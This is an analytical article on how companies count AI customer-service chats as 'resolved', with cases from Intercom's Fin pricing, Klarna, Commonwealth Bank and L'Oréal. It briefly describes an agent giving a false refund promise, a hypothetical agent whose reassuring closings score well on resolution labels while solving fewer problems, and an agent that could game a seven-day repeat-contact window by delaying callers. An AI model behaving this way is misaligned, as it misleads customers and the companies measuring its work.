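Most customers leave no rating after a service chat, so companies often judge an agent by how many problems it resolves. The payments company Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia both announced that AI had taken over work from their service staff, then later changed their approach. Their experience matters for models that predict whether an agent resolved a customer's problem, because these models learn from conversations that a company has already labelled "resolved" or "unresolved" and reproduce any mistakes in the labels. It is not evidence about user simulators, since neither company is known to have trained its agent on simulated customers.

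### What counts as resolved

A company can count a problem as resolved when the customer confirms that it is, stops writing, or never reaches a human employee. Software can record all three automatically, but only a confirmation shows what the customer thought.

The rules for counting resolutions are most explicit where payment depends on them. Intercom, a software company, sells a service agent called Fin and charges businesses $0.99 for each successful outcome. The table shows how the pricing terms treat some common ways a conversation can end.

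| What happens after Fin answers | Counted as | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| The customer writes "That helped" | Confirmed resolution | $0.99 |
| The customer writes nothing for 24 hours | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| The customer is frustrated and just leaves | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | Resolution deducted | None |
| The customer asks for a person | Escalation | None |
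| Fin hands over to staff because the business's procedure tells it to | Procedure handoff | $0.99 |

The terms count a chat as resolved when the customer goes silent, whether the customer got an answer or gave up. Fin is supposed to pass frustrated customers to a human free of charge, but it can do so only if it detects the frustration. A chat that ends with a false promise of a refund, like the one Meituan's food-delivery agent made, would probably count as a resolution too.

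The deduction for returning customers corrects some of these mistakes, even when the customer comes back in a later billing period. But the terms mention only a return to the same conversation. If the customer phones the business or opens a new chat instead, the original resolution apparently stays on the bill.

Billed outcomes also differ from Fin's resolution rate, the share of conversations it resolves without human involvement. If Fin resolves 60 of 100 conversations and hands over 10 more as instructed, the business pays for 70 outcomes, but the resolution rate is 60%.

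Marketing can make the definition of a resolution sound stricter than it is. According to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom launched Fin in 2023 with a charge that applied "only when a customer confirms" that the answer had worked. Under the current terms, Intercom also charges when the customer does not reply, so a business cannot treat its bill as a count of satisfied customers.

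### Seventy resolved chats, fifty solved problems

Suppose an agent handles 100 chats and the company counts 70 as resolved. Within a week, 20 of those 70 customers phone about the same problem. If the other 50 got what they needed, the true resolution rate is 50%, and 29% of the "resolved" chats (20 of 70) are mislabelled.

A model that predicted these labels perfectly would still forecast a resolution rate of 70%, 20 points too high. That error would misdirect training if it were larger for some ways of answering than for others. It is larger for the invented rival in the next table, whose closing messages are more reassuring.

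| Per 100 chats | Original agent | Reassuring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as resolved | 70 | 78 |
| Of these, customers who phone within a week | 20 | 33 |
| Actually resolved | 50 | 45 |

Training on the label would favour the reassuring agent, although it solves five fewer problems and causes 13 more phone calls.

Subtracting repeat contacts gives a better label if the company can match a phone call to an earlier chat. But some customers call about something new, and counting them as failures understates how many problems the agent resolved. Others give up or take their business elsewhere without calling, so they are still counted as resolved. If 10 of the 50 customers who did not phone had given up, the original agent's true count would be 40.

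An agent could also learn to exploit the time limit. If repeat contacts count only within seven days, telling customers to allow ten days for a refund would delay many of their calls past the deadline, even if the agent had never filed the refund.

### Klarna's assistant and its return to human staff

In February 2024, Klarna announced first-month results for an assistant powered by OpenAI's technology. It reported 2.3 million conversations and compared the assistant's work to that of 700 full-time agents (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna said customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11 and were as satisfied as those served by humans. The company expected a financial improvement of $40 million (Fortune, 2024).

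The release also reported a 25% drop in repeat inquiries, which Klarna attributed to more accurate resolution. This is better evidence of resolution than silence after a chat, because it counts customers who came back. But the percentage alone doesn't show how many customers were affected. Repeat inquiries could have fallen from 20 per 100 customers to 15, or from 4 to 3. The assistant had also been live for only a month, so the figure would miss customers who discovered on a later bill that Klarna had not corrected a charge.

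The satisfaction comparison depends on which questions the assistant received. If it handled the simpler two-thirds of chats and staff handled the rest, equal satisfaction would be less impressive than it sounds.

Klarna linked the assistant to a smaller workforce. Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* reported in August 2024 that the company had already shed hundreds of jobs and expected to shed more.

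In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). He promised to invest in human support and said customers should always be able to reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which service workers log in remotely when they want to work. More than a year after its announcement about 700 agents' worth of work, Klarna was still outsourcing to a "few thousand human agents", whom it hoped these remote workers would eventually replace.

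Klarna kept the assistant. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance service agents. Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks later that month. In *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) describes the change as an adjustment rather than a retreat.

Siemiatkowski did not correct any of the 2024 figures in his remark about quality. The assistant could have reduced repeat inquiries overall while serving people with complicated disputes badly, and an average would not show that. Checking would require separate repeat-contact rates for each kind of request.

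Klarna's financial gains from its AI assistant appear to have lasted. In November 2025, CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). The agent figure measures workload, not whether customers' problems were solved. If Klarna calculates it from the number of conversations, it rises when a customer has to ask the same question twice.

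Klarna spent $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, 14% more than the $51 million it spent a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). Over the same period, revenue grew by 27% and the value of purchases by 18%, according to the same results announcement. These costs grew more slowly than the business, which is consistent with savings from the assistant. However, the cost figure also covers other operations, and it doesn't measure whether customers got the help they needed.

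Klarna does collect more relevant data through surveys after phone and chat contacts with first-line support, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, which the board signed in February 2026. The surveys measure satisfaction and "Contact Resolution", meaning whether Klarna resolved the customer's reason for getting in touch. The report's description of the surveys includes no results. Asking customers is better than interpreting their silence, although customers who answer soon after a chat may not yet know whether their problem is resolved.

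The annual report also confirms that Klarna still uses outside service firms. Customers can ask for a human agent or a callback if the assistant cannot solve their problem.

### Commonwealth Bank's missing drop in calls

The dispute at Commonwealth Bank concerned calls that a voice bot was supposed to have eliminated. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* explains that the bank introduced the bot in June 2025 to ask callers what they need and pass them to a suitable specialist. In late July the bank placed 45 customer-service jobs under review. It had said that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to a union statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

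Staff gave a very different account. The Finance Sector Union reported in *WIN*, a notice to members, that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

The bank reversed the cuts in August. In a statement in Digital Nation's *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, it called the original assessment an "error" that "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank apologised and let the 45 employees choose to stay, move to another job in the bank or leave. The union said more specifically that management had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months.

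The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls, since the bot may have removed 2,000 a week while something else added more. Microsoft, which has since built a service platform with the bank, puts the contact centre's traffic at 50,000 phone calls a day. Over a seven-day week, 2,000 calls would be about 0.6% of that traffic, so ordinary variation could easily hide the reduction. The bank could have measured the bot's effect more reliably by sending a random share of callers straight to staff and comparing how many calls each group made over the following weeks.

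The reduction in calls also looks small for 45 jobs. According to 2025 data cited by CX Foundation (2026), the bank had more than 2,400 contact-centre agents. At 50,000 calls a day, each agent would handle about 146 calls a week, so 2,000 fewer calls a week would free about 14 agents. This estimate is rough because some agents probably answer messages instead of calls, and a bot that sorts callers could also shorten the remaining calls.

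These facts do not show that the bot served callers badly. The union did not attribute the increase to people calling back in its notice, and the bot's job was to direct callers rather than solve their problems. The mistake was to plan staffing around the calls AI seemed to remove, when the workload depended on how many calls still came in.

By 2026 the bank was using AI more widely. Its new platform handles more than two million voice and messaging conversations a month. A central agent works out what the customer wants and sends simple questions to a chatbot, while regulated matters such as fraud disputes follow a fixed procedure. If a customer's language suggests they are vulnerable, a human specialist takes over.

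Microsoft reports that about 84.6% of CommBank's self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were "resolved end-to-end in the messaging channel", a figure that Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*, attributes to the bank. Microsoft's account does not define "resolved" or report how many of these customers later phoned. If the bank counts every interaction that stayed in the messaging channel as resolved, the figure would include customers who gave up on the chatbot and phoned the next morning.

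A resolution rate for "self-service" could also exclude customers who go straight to human staff. Suppose 1,000 customers write to a bank, 300 go straight to staff, and the chatbot resolves 592 of the other 700 requests. The bank could truthfully report a self-service resolution rate of 84.6%, although the chatbot resolved only 59% of all requests.

### Gains in speed

Speed is easier to measure than resolution, but it can hide failures, since an agent can shorten a case by ending it too early. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that AI tools reduced L’Oréal's case-handling time by 64%. Advisers used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a prompt instead.

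For that task, the time saved is probably a real improvement, because a human adviser is still involved and the customer can quickly find out whether the code works. The overall 64% is harder to interpret without knowing how many customers had to contact L'Oréal again.

Nubank's live test of a new model is stronger evidence of a gain, because self-service rose without a significant change in customers' ratings. However, customers gave those ratings before a replacement card could reach them.
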